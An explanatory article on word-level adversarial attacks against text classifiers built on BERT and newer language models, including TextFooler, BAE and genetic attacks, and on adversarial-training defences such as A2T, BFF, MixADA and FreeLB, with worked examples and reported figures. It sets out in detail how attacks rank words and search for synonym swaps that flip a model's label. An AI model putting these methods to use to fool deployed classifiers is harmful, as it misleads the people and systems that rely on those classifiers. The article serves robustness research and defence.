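# Adversarial training against word-level attacks on text classifiers, and its limits

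## What is a word-level attack on a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news items into world, sports, business and science. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, and for years the standard one was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers fine-tune it for a task by training it further on labelled examples. The network represents each word or word piece as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the embeddings to compute a score for every category. It outputs the category with the highest score, and that score, scaled to a probability, is its confidence.

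A word-level attack searches for word replacements that make a classifier mislabel a text. It changes a few words, ideally so that a human reader would still give the text its original label. The altered text is called an adversarial example, and the classifier under attack is called the victim model.

The idea comes from work on images. In 2013 researchers showed that a faint, carefully chosen pattern of noise could change a network's answer about a picture. The illustration in TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to an open-source library of attacks on language models, is a photograph of a pig that the network takes for an airliner. Nobody can see the noise. Text offers no counterpart, since two texts that nobody can tell apart are the same text, and so the usual definition settles for similarity. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*,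 a comparison of defences, take a classifier f and a text x with correct label y, and count x′ as a valid adversarial example when

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ε is the lowest score they accept. The score usually comes from another neural network, and a high one does not guarantee that readers would find the meaning unchanged.

### What the attacker can see

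An attacker who has the model's parameters can find the words that matter most by computing gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each embedding. Most word-level attacks assume less access. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) gave their attacker no knowledge of the architecture, the parameters or the training data. The attacker could only send queries, each of which submits a text and returns the model's answer with its confidence scores.

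Some attacks need only the classifier's predicted label, not its confidence score. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) picks 30% of the positions in the text at random and substitutes random synonyms there until the label changes. It then restores the original words one by one for as long as the label stays wrong, and optimises the resulting text further.

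An attacker with no access to the target model could build adversarial examples against another model and hope that they also fool the target. In tests by Jin and colleagues on long film reviews, these examples mostly failed to transfer. A recurrent network, an older design than BERT, still classified 85.1% of the texts that had fooled BERT correctly. Most of an attack's effectiveness comes from querying the target model.

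### The four parts of an attack

Every attack in the TextAttack library has a goal, a source of replacements, a set of constraints and a search method. The goal is usually to make the classifier give any wrong answer. The source of replacements supplies the synonym set, which is the set of words that may replace a given word. This source can be a thesaurus, a table of embeddings or a language model. The constraints reject candidates that would damage the text too much. The search method determines which words to try, in what order and in what combination.

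An attack without constraints can always succeed by rewriting the text. Yet Li, Xu and colleagues found that most existing attacks set no limit on the share of words they changed, and that some replaced every word in a sentence. For their own tests, they required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, allowed at most 50 synonyms per word, and capped queries at 50 times the length of the text, or 2,200 queries for a 44-word news item. They also capped the share of changed words at 30% for AG News, a set of short news items in four topics, and at 10% for IMDB, a set of film reviews about five times as long.

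### TextFooler on one short review

Researchers have used TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, as a benchmark for later attacks and defences. One of the paper's examples is a line from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The review is plainly negative, and the victim model, a recurrent network, classified it correctly before the attack.

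TextFooler begins by ranking the words. It deletes one word at a time, queries the network on the remainder, and takes the drop in confidence as the importance of the missing word w:

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w),

where F is the confidence in the correct label. If the network's confidence in "negative" were 0.95 for the whole review and 0.60 without "contrived", that word would score 0.35. When a deletion flips the answer by itself, the formula also adds the rise in confidence in the new label, which pushes the word up the list. Twelve words cost twelve queries. The attack then sets aside stop words, in this case "the", "in", "are" and "from", because replacing them would wreck the grammar, and eight candidates remain.

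Suppose that "contrived" ranks first. TextFooler finds the 50 words whose embeddings are closest to its own by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. It uses embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. TextFooler discards words with a similarity below 0.7 and words that are a different part of speech, then tries each remaining word in the sentence. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a single vector, scores how close each new sentence is to the previous version. TextFooler discards candidates that score below a threshold, and the victim model classifies the rest.

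If any candidate changes the network's classification, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the network's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. Three replacements were enough to make the network classify this review as positive: "engineered" for "contrived", "circumstances" for "situations" and "fully" for "totally".

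According to a comment in the code of TextAttack, which contains its own version of TextFooler, the original program accepted neighbours with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the paper gives 0.7 as the minimum. TextAttack's version lets nouns and verbs replace each other, and it skips the sentence check for texts shorter than 15 words. The review above has 12 words, so TextAttack would not apply the check to it.

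TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on one-line film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries per text. On AG News, it cut accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, using an average of 357 queries. Much of the drop depends on how the attack ranks the words. When Jin and colleagues picked the words to replace at random and changed nothing else, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on the reviews and 80.8% on AG News.

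### Why an attack has to search

A text with ten replaceable words and five substitutes for each has 6^10 possible versions, or about 60 million, because each position can also keep its original word. No attacker will query them all. TextFooler searches greedily, settling one word at a time and never going back. For this text it needs one query for the original, ten for the deletions and at most fifty for the substitutes. However, two replacements may change the classifier's answer only in combination, and a greedy search can pass over one of them because it had little effect on its own.

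Five other attacks recur in research on defences, and they differ from TextFooler mainly in where they find replacements and how they search.

- PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, comes from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*; it takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and orders the words by their importance together with the effect of the best synonym on the confidence.
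- BAE, from Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, blanks out a word and lets BERT fill the gap, so that the replacement fits the context, and it can also insert new words.
- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, also uses BERT for its replacements but leaves the original word in place while BERT predicts alternatives, which keeps them closer in meaning and requires only one pass through BERT for the whole text.
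- The genetic attack, from Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, keeps a population of altered copies, recombines the ones that come closest to fooling the victim model, and mutates them with further word swaps.
- PSO, short for particle swarm optimisation, comes from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019); it replaces words with others that share their sememes, the smallest units of meaning in a dictionary called HowNet, and moves a swarm of candidate texts towards the best ones so far.

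In a particle swarm attack, each candidate text is called a "position", and its "velocity" is a list of probabilities, one per word, that the word will change at the next step. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) uses the same scheme but takes its replacements from a different source.

The words BERT predicts from context can reverse a sentence's meaning. In "the food was good", for example, "bad" fits the context as well as "good" does. Garg and Ramakrishnan therefore filter BERT's predictions by sentence similarity, and Li, Ma and colleagues use a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms when the task is sentiment classification.

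The BERT-Attack paper reports better results for greedy attacks than for a genetic attack, which searches over a population of texts, although Li, Xu and colleagues write that population search usually does better. On AG News, the genetic attack used 3,495 queries per text and left a fine-tuned BERT at 51% accuracy. The greedy attacks were more effective with fewer queries: TextFooler used 357 and left 12.5%, while BERT-Attack used 213 and left 10.6%. These figures don't compare search methods alone, because the genetic attack works under tighter constraints. In the configuration that *TextAttack* (2020) lists, it can change at most a fifth of the words and chooses among eight neighbours per word, compared with TextFooler's fifty. Each new word must also pass a language model's check that it fits the context. Most tests of defences use greedy attacks. Li, Xu and colleagues tried the genetic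 attack and PSO in preliminary runs but dropped both because they were slow and did poorly under a limit on queries.

### Three measures of success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after the attacker tries to change the answer. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack makes incorrect.

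The guide from TextAttack works through a small case. A recurrent network classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack left the other 43 alone, as the model had them wrong already. It overturned 128 of the 157, a success rate of 81.5%, and 29 correct answers survived, which is 14.5% of the 200. The three measures are therefore tied together:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

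Li, Xu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 94.5% for a fine-tuned BERT on AG News and a success rate of 79.6% for TextFooler. The formula gives 94.5 × 0.204, or about 19.3%, and they report 19.1%. The gap arises because they measured clean accuracy on the full test set and the other two figures on a sample of 1,000 texts.

The success rate can mislead on its own because it excludes texts the model misclassified before the attack. A classifier with 70% clean accuracy that loses 60% of its correct answers ends at 28% accuracy, while one with 95% clean accuracy that loses 68% ends at about 30%. The second classifier is slightly more accurate under attack, even though the attack on it had a higher success rate. Many papers add the average number of queries as a fourth measure, since an attack that needs thousands of queries is easier to notice and more expensive to run.

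### Edits to letters, and added text

Word replacement is one of several kinds of attack. Character-level attacks alter the spelling of the most important words by swapping, dropping or inserting letters. They try to keep the text looking the same, while word replacement tries to keep its meaning the same. A misspelt word may be an unfamiliar string of word pieces to the classifier, even though a reader can easily recognize it. A spellchecker can undo many of these edits, but it won't correct "engineered" to "contrived". TextBugger, an attack often used to test defences, mixes typos with synonyms. Other attacks keep all the original words and add new ones. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested BAE in a mode that only inserts words beside existing ones. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, it reduced a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 95% to 25%, compared with 31% for the mode that only replaces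 words. Training a classifier to withstand synonyms does not necessarily expose it to misspellings or inserted words.

### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

Most of the figures so far date from 2019 to 2021, but the attacks still work on newer models. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, attacked classifiers built on six language models, the newest of which was Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Their baseline is about as simple as a word-level attack can be. It removes one word at a time to find the most influential one, tries that word's WordNet synonyms in turn, and moves on to the next word if the classifier's answer doesn't change. They ran it on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

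| Victim model | IMDB: clean accuracy | IMDB: attack success rate | AG News: clean accuracy | AG News: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92% | 99% | 95% | 73% |
| DeBERTa | 94% | 70% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-2 | 94% | 90% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-Neo | 93% | 98% | 93% | 71% |
| T5 | 90% | 99% | 95% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 92% | 98% | 96% | 67% |

By the formula above, Llama 3 keeps about 2% accuracy on the film reviews and 32% on the news items. However, the attack had no limit on how many words it could change, and on AG News it changed between 26% and 29% of the words in texts of about forty words. Belde and colleagues had no human readers check the results, which they list as a limitation. Their contribution was to reduce the number of queries the attack needs. One variant first finds the most influential sentence and then looks for words inside it. Against DistilBERT on IMDB,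 this cut the queries per successful attack from 425 to 362 and lowered the success rate by one point.

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) returned to the genetic approach in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. Their attack, GAversary, picks words at random and chooses replacements that suit the neighbouring words. It reduced a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on one-line film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%. In the same test, BAE reduced accuracy to 36.5%, and A2T, which ranks words by gradient, reduced it to 59.8%. GAversary changed about 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE and 12% for A2T, and it applied no filter for part of speech or sentence similarity.

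On AG News, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy to 73.2%, while TextFooler reduced it to 12.5% in 2019 and to 19.1% under the limits set by Li, Xu and colleagues. Each attack targeted a fine-tuned BERT, so the difference probably comes from the attacks. GAversary made 218 queries per text and changed 12% of the words, while TextFooler in its original form made 357 queries and changed 22%. Accuracy under attack depends on the model, the attack and the limits on the attack, so two figures are comparable only when the attack and the limits are the same.

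## How does training on generated adversarial text work?

Adversarial training uses an attack to produce training data. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that is near zero when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Adversarial training also reduces the loss on texts that the attack has altered, which keep their original labels, so the classifier learns from the kind of word replacement an attacker would choose.

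### The min-max objective

The aim is a classifier whose loss stays low even on the worst version of each text that an attacker may produce. Researchers write this as a minimum with a maximum inside it:

min over θ of (1/N) Σₙ [ max over x′ in S(xₙ) of L(f(x′; θ), yₙ) ].

Here θ is the parameters of the classifier f, N is the number of training texts, yₙ is the correct label of the text xₙ, L is the loss, and S(xₙ) is the set of allowed versions of the text, including the original. The inner maximum is the highest loss among those versions, and the outer minimum is over the parameters, to make the average of these highest losses as low as possible. In *MPAT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write the objective for shifted embeddings, so the maximum is over all shifts up to a fixed length.

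Suppose a review has three allowed versions, the original and two altered ones, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the original, and 0.90 and 0.20 on the altered versions. Classifier B gives it 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. A has the lower loss on the original, 0.01 against 0.16. But A's loss on its worst version is 1.61 and B's is 0.29, so B is better under the min-max objective.

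With images, an algorithm can approach the inner maximum by following the gradient, because it can change every pixel by a tiny amount. Words can't be changed this way, since a small step away from the embedding of "film" usually leads to a vector that belongs to no word. For long texts, it is also impossible to try every version that synonym swaps can produce. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, estimate that an average IMDB review has 2.27 × 10^64 versions, even under a strict filter on synonyms. For SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, they estimate only about 28 per sentence.

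Adversarial training on text uses whichever altered version of an example the search finds. The loss on that version may be well below the true maximum, so a low training loss does not prove that the classifier is safe. Many attacks also stop at the first version that changes the classifier's answer, even when another version would raise the loss further.

### When to generate the examples

Adversarial data augmentation is the simplest procedure. Researchers train a classifier, attack it once on its own training texts, add the altered texts to the training set with their original labels, and train a new classifier on the combined set. Ivgi and Berant call this offline augmentation, and they found that earlier work on word-level attacks had used only this method to improve classifiers. The method needs no special training code, and the TextAttack library includes modules for it.

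A procedure that takes more computation repeats the attack before each epoch, which is one pass through the training set, so that it targets the current classifier. The procedure that takes the most computation generates examples at every training step, when the algorithm updates the parameters on a small batch of texts. Ivgi and Berant fill half of each batch with original texts and the other half with newly attacked texts. They call this online augmentation.

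Attacking 20,000 texts once per epoch takes 60,000 attacks over three epochs, whether the attacks run between epochs or between steps. Running them between steps takes more graphics memory, because many attacks need a sentence encoder or a second language model, which must then share the graphics processor with the classifier. Generating the examples before each epoch avoids this, but the classifier then trains on examples made against a version of itself up to one epoch old.

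Adversarial examples go stale as a classifier trains because each one exploits the weaknesses of a particular model. Once the classifier has learned to handle "engineered" in place of "contrived", the stored example no longer raises its loss, but the classifier may still fail on a different synonym. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* that even a change of random seed can make most examples stale. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and used TextFooler to build a set of altered reviews, on which this model's accuracy was 3.5%. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data with a new seed. The second model classified 76.6% of the same set correctly, but it was just as easy to attack, as its accuracy fell to 1.6% when they ran TextFooler against it directly.

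Fresh examples are not always better, however. Si and colleagues also compared generating examples once with regenerating them at each epoch, using SST-2 and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT that Facebook released in 2019. RoBERTa kept 41.9% accuracy under PWWS and 16.8% under TextFooler when trained on examples generated once, but only 28.8% and 7.7% when the examples were regenerated. They attribute this to the classifier being poorly trained in the early epochs, so that attacks on it produced easy examples. If they are right, ordinary training before the first attack should help.

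Regenerating adversarial text takes the least computation when the same attack can be used on the whole dataset. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) put the same short phrase in front of every text, which is an added-text attack, not a word-level one. Because they needed only a few phrases per round, they ran 100 rounds of attack and retraining in about two hours. Accuracy on negative film-review sentences with a phrase in front rose from 3% to 33% when each round included the original training sentences, and to 49% when it left them out. These figures come from one choice of random seeds, and the accuracy fluctuated from round to round.

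### A2T: attacking a fifth of the training set each epoch

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed an attack for use in training, where speed matters more than finding every weakness. They call the attack and the training method built on it A2T, short for "attacking to training". It minimises the average over the training texts of

L(θ, x, y) + α L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y),

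where A(θ, x, y) is the adversarial example that the attack finds against the current parameters. The min-max objective counts only the worst version of each text, while this sum also counts the original. The weight α sets the balance between the two losses. Yoo and Qi set it to 1 and did not try other values.

The training runs as follows:

1. Train the classifier for one epoch on the original texts.
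2. Shuffle the training set and attack one text after another, discarding failed attacks, until the adversarial examples number 20% of the training set.
3. Train for one epoch on the original texts and the adversarial examples together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, each time attacking the current classifier and discarding the previous examples.

With 20,000 training reviews from IMDB, the target is 4,000 adversarial examples per epoch, but the attack may not produce that many. On test reviews, A2T's success rate against BERT was 42.9% after ordinary training and 12.7% after A2T training. If the rate on training reviews is similar, attacking all 20,000 late in training would produce only about 2,500 examples, and step 2 would end below the target because there would be no reviews left to attack.

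A larger share of adversarial examples does not seem to help much. Yoo and Qi varied the share from zero to 100% on IMDB and got the most robust classifier at 20%, with small differences between the other settings. Si and colleagues also saw no consistent gain when they varied it from 25% to 100% on SST-2 and from 5% to 20% on IMDB.

#### How the attack saves time

TextFooler's ranking takes one query per word. A2T computes the importance of the word xᵢ from the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding eᵢ:

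I(xᵢ) = ‖∇ L(θ, x, y)‖₁, with the gradient taken with respect to eᵢ.

The norm is the sum of the absolute values. If embeddings had three numbers and the gradient for a word were (0.3, −0.5, 0.1), the word's importance would be 0.9. When the classifier splits a word into pieces, A2T averages over the pieces. One forward and one backward pass give the importance of every word. The ranking is only a guide, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, and replacing a word makes a large change.

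A2T then works down the ranking and replaces one word at a time, as TextFooler does, but under tighter limits. For each word, it considers 20 neighbours instead of 50, taken from the same kind of synonym-adjusted table, called counter-fitted embeddings. Yoo and Qi compute these neighbours in advance and store them. A neighbour must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word and be the same part of speech. The altered text must also score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original, and no more than 10% of its words may change.

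The similarity score comes from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. TextFooler instead uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can take up nine gigabytes of graphics memory. DistilBERT needs about a tenth of that.

Yoo and Qi allow 200 queries per text during training, compared with 2,000 when they test a finished classifier with A2T. An average IMDB review has about 240 words, so ranking the words by deleting each in turn would use up the 200 queries before the attack replaced any word.

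They timed three attacks on a BERT classifier, using 1,000 IMDB reviews:

| Attack | Time for 1,000 reviews | Time per review |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 seconds | 17.3 seconds |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| A2T | 5,988 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The change of ranking accounts for three quarters of the time saved. Attacking 4,000 reviews still takes almost seven hours with A2T, compared with about 19 with TextFooler, and training needs at least 4,000 attacks before each of its three epochs. Yoo and Qi shorten the wait by splitting the attacks across several graphics processors when available.

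#### Synonyms or words that fit the context

Yoo and Qi also built a variant, A2T-MLM, in which the replacements come from BERT, a masked language model (MLM) trained to fill in missing words. It works the same way as the embedding version, except that it has no word-similarity threshold.

A table of embeddings has no information about the sentence, so a substitute taken from it can be a synonym for the wrong sense, which makes the text clumsy. The words BERT predicts usually fit the grammar and the context, but some reverse the meaning. A reversed meaning does more damage in training than clumsy wording, because the new sentence keeps its old label, so the classifier learns from a wrong label. Yoo and Qi suspect that such mislabelled examples are why A2T-MLM tends to lower clean accuracy, which A2T mostly preserves or slightly improves.

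Embedding tables can also suggest substitutes that change a text's meaning. In examples produced under TextFooler's rules, Ivgi and Berant found a positive review in which "unconvincing" had replaced "compelling".

### Searching against random sampling

A slow attack is worth using in training only if its examples improve the classifier more than examples that are faster to generate. Ivgi and Berant tested this by fixing the set of allowed word replacements and varying how and when they chose among them. They trained BERT on movie reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, and a large version of RoBERTa on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

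The researchers took synonyms from an existing dictionary and removed those that changed the part of speech or scored too low on sentence similarity. They also removed those that made the text more than 25% less predictable to GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. An attack could change at most 10% of the words. To check whether the original labels still applied, they had 25 graduate students classify original and attacked texts. The students' accuracy fell from 98% to 96% on IMDB and from 97% to 94.4% on SST-2. On BoolQ it fell from 89% to 83.5%, so some of the altered paragraphs may no longer support the original answer.

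In addition to TextFooler, they used their own attack, BFF (best-first search over a factorised graph). BFF tests one random synonym for each replaceable word and measures the classifier's confidence. It then tries the full set of synonyms only at the promising positions. With 100 replaceable words and four synonyms each, a step needs about 104 queries instead of 400.

BFF also keeps every text it has scored and always continues from the one with the lowest confidence in the correct label, so it can return to a version it passed over earlier. In the paper's example, the best single replacement lowers the confidence to 0.60 and the second best to 0.65, but only the second leads to versions below 0.5, where the predicted label changes. A greedy search would continue only from the first replacement and miss those versions.

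Ivgi and Berant also tried picking replacements at random instead of searching for them. Offline, they added one to twelve random versions of each text to the training set without querying the classifier. Online, they drew 1,000 random versions of a text at each step and trained on the one for which the classifier gave the correct label the lowest probability. They counted a test text as correct under attack only if neither BFF nor TextFooler could change the classifier's answer within 2,000 queries.

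| Added training examples | SST-2: accuracy under attack | IMDB: accuracy under attack | BoolQ: accuracy under attack | IMDB: training time, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1 |
| Random, offline, one per text | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | 1.5 |
| Random, offline, eight per text | 83.3% | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8 |
| TextFooler, offline | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 56 |
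| BFF, offline | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60 |
| TextFooler, online | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58 |
| Random, online | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 249 |
| BFF, online | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271 |

On IMDB, eight random versions per text protected the classifier better than one BFF example per text, and training took less than a seventh of the time. Random sampling had the advantage of supplying eight times as many new texts, and a single random version gave 50.3%, less than a single BFF example. Random versions take so little time that a researcher can add more of them, but twelve per text gave 60.1%, no better than eight.

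Online generation helped more than a better search did. With TextFooler on IMDB, switching from offline to online generation raised accuracy under attack from 49.0% to 67.4% and hardly changed the training time. On BoolQ, the same switch raised accuracy by about four points and more than tripled the training time.

On SST-2, BFF's advantage online was only 0.7 points, about the size of the variation between runs. This makes the result easier to reconcile with Si and colleagues' finding that regeneration was harmful, since they tested it only on SST-2. Ivgi and Berant's rules allow few versions of a short sentence, so a fixed set of examples covers many of them, but it covers almost none of the versions of a long review. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also differ in their attacks and in how much the attacker may change.

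On IMDB, all the online figures and both offline figures for search attacks come from single runs because training took so long. Repeated runs of the faster methods had standard deviations of up to about two points, so the lead of online BFF over offline BFF is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between online TextFooler and online random sampling could be due to chance.

The classifier trained online with BFF also kept 81.9% accuracy on IMDB against a genetic attack that was not used in training, compared with 54.1% for the ordinary classifier. The genetic attack used a different search method but chose from the same synonyms, so the test did not cover new word substitutions.

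Zhang and colleagues' method, MPAT, prepares random versions of each text before training. It paraphrases the text in several ways, replaces some words in the paraphrases with random synonyms, and drops the results that a language model scores as too unlikely. At each training step, it samples one version, shifts its embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on the result in place of the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the distance between the network's last hidden layer on the original and on the altered text. Only the embedding shift adapts to the classifier, since the random versions are generated independently of it.

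### Training a second network to attack

A search starts over on every text, even if the same replacement has just fooled the classifier on another one. In *LexicalAT*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) instead trained a second network, the generator, to make the replacements. It reads a text and assigns each word one of five actions: keep it, or replace it with a synonym, a broader term, a narrower term or a neighbour (a word that shares the same broader term). WordNet supplies the new word. For example, "hamburger" may become "sandwich", a broader term, and "elephant" may become "donkey", a neighbour.

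Such changes often alter the facts, but Xu and colleagues worked only on sentiment, which depends less on details such as the animal a review mentions. They advise dropping any relation that is likely to change the label in a given dataset. The generated text can also be rough. In one of their examples, "the biggest disappointments of the year" became "the biggest boredom of the period".

The generator earns a reward equal to the drop in the log-probability of the correct label:

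r = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x̂),

where x̂ is the altered text. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. Picking a word from a list has no gradient, so Xu and colleagues used policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning that makes actions more probable when they bring a higher reward than expected.

The classifier was first trained on the original texts until it stopped improving, and the generator was then trained against it for three epochs. After that, the two were trained in alternation. In each round, the generator altered a text without running a search and updated its parameters from the reward. The classifier then trained on the altered text, followed by the original so that it would not lose what it had learned from ordinary text. This training raised the accuracy of a large BERT by between 0.1 and 0.7 points on unaltered test texts from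 four sentiment datasets.

### Mixing examples

However a method produces its altered texts, they cover only a tiny part of what an attacker can write. Si and colleagues tried to cover more of it with blends of existing examples. Their method, MixADA, starts with ordinary adversarial data augmentation, then takes random pairs from the enlarged training set and averages them:

x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ŷ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

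The algorithm draws a new random weight λ between 0 and 1 for each blend. If λ is 0.7, and xᵢ is positive and xⱼ is negative, the classifier should give the blend a 70% probability of being "positive". A pair can be two originals, two adversarial examples or one of each.

Words can't be averaged, so the method blends vectors inside the network. It runs both texts through BERT up to layer 7, 9 or 12, chosen at random, and mixes the results there. The SMix version blends only the vector that represents the whole text, while TMix blends the vectors of all the word pieces. The total loss is the ordinary loss on the original and adversarial texts plus the loss on the blends.

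Against TextFooler on IMDB, RoBERTa kept 6.4% accuracy after ordinary training, 12.5% after adversarial data augmentation and 51.8% after MixADA with TMix. BERT gained much less in the same test, rising from 1.6% to 4.5% with TMix and to 17.4% with SMix. Blending original texts without any adversarial examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy to 21.1%, so part of its gain came from the mixing.

*Adapters Mixup* (2024) points out that ordinary and adversarial training are the two extremes of blending an original text with its adversarial version. The classifier trains only on clean text when the mixing coefficient λ always gives the original full weight, and only on adversarial text when λ always gives it none. *Adapters Mixup* applies this idea to parameters instead of examples by mixing adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a pre-trained model.

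## Why do some methods perturb word vectors instead of words?

Some training methods avoid the slow search for word replacements by shifting the word embeddings instead. Each number in an embedding can change by any amount, so one backward pass through the network gives the direction in which a small shift raises the loss fastest. These methods add a shift in that direction, called a perturbation, and train the classifier on the shifted embeddings with the original label. The simplest version needs no synonym set, sentence encoder or separate query for each candidate word.

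The drawback is that the shifted vectors usually don't correspond to real words, so an attacker couldn't type them. Training on them protects against word replacement only if what the classifier learns carries over to the vectors of real words.

### One step along the gradient

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the idea to text in order to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. They wrote that they did not intend it as a defence, because the shifted vectors map to no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embeddings. They join the embeddings of a text into one long vector s and compute

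r = −ε g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ).

Here g points towards a higher probability of the correct label y, so the minus sign makes the shift r point the opposite way, and ε sets its length. The training loss is the ordinary loss on s plus the loss on s + r. Training could make any shift of fixed length harmless by making the embedding vectors very long, so Miyato and colleagues rescaled them to keep their size constant.

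On IMDB, this training reduced the error of a recurrent network from 7.39% to 6.21%. Replacing r with random noise only reduced it to 7.20%. With about 240 words per review and 256 numbers per embedding, the shift has about 61,000 numbers, so a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. A random shift typically changes the loss by about 1/√61,000, or 0.4%, of the change from an equally long shift along the gradient, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

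A variant, virtual adversarial training, penalises the difference between the classifier's predictions on the original and shifted embeddings. This requires no labels, so Miyato and colleagues could also train on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and the error fell to 5.91%.

The training also changed the embeddings. In the ordinary network, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", since the two words appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training it was the nineteenth.

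The shifts were much too small to turn one word into another. After the rescaling, a typical embedding has a length of roughly 16. A shift of length 5, which worked well on IMDB, moves each word of an average review by about 0.3 if every word moves equally far. In the ordinary network, the nearest neighbour of "great" had a cosine distance of 0.244, which is a gap of about 11 for vectors of that length. The shift would not reach another word even if it were applied entirely to "great".

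*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) describes a version that directs the shift towards the vectors of existing words. The perturbation is easier to interpret, but accuracy barely changed in the paper's first sentiment test, where the error was 6.08%, compared with 6.12% for the original method.

### Several steps and a limit

The gradient describes the loss only near the current point, so a single long step may miss the most harmful shift. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers first used for adversarial training on images, takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The update is

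δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α g(δₜ) / ‖g(δₜ)‖ ).

Here δₜ is the shift after t steps, α is the step size, and g(δₜ) is the gradient of the loss at the shifted embeddings. If the shift's length, or norm, exceeds ε, the projection Π shortens it to ε and keeps its direction. This norm limit applies to the combined shift of all the embeddings in a text.

Suppose a text has a single embedding with two numbers, the gradient is (3, 4) and the step size is 0.1. The gradient's length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing the gradient by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by 0.1 gives a movement of (0.06, 0.08). The loss rises by about 0.06 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.5. A movement of the same length at right angles, (0.08, −0.06), would leave the loss about the same.

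If the next gradient points the same way, the shift grows to (0.12, 0.16), which has a length of 0.2. If the gradient has turned to (4, −3), the shift becomes (0.14, 0.02), with a length of about 0.14. No step can add more than α to the length, so for a search that starts from zero

‖δₜ‖ ≤ ‖δₜ₋₁‖ + α ≤ ‖δₜ₋₂‖ + 2α ≤ … ≤ tα.

Ten steps of 0.1 move the embeddings by at most 1, so a limit of 1 never takes effect. A limit of 0.15 would shorten a shift of (0.12, 0.16) to (0.09, 0.12). A limit of 0.01 would cut even the first step to a tenth of its length, (0.006, 0.008). Further steps could then change the shift's direction but not lengthen it.

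### FreeLB

PGD multiplies the cost of training. With three steps, each batch needs three backward passes to find the shift and a fourth to update the classifier's parameters. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, noted that a backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also produce the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD throws the parameter gradients from the intermediate steps away, and FreeLB keeps them. For each batch, it

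1. starts from a small random shift;
2. runs the classifier on the shifted embeddings, stores the parameter gradient, and moves the shift one step up the loss;
3. repeats step 2 until it has taken K steps, usually two or three;
4. averages the K parameter gradients and updates the parameters once.

The result is the same as training on a batch K times as large, which contains every intermediate version of each text. The name FreeLB is short for "free large-batch". An earlier method updated the parameters after every step, so they had already changed between when it computed a shift and when it used it.

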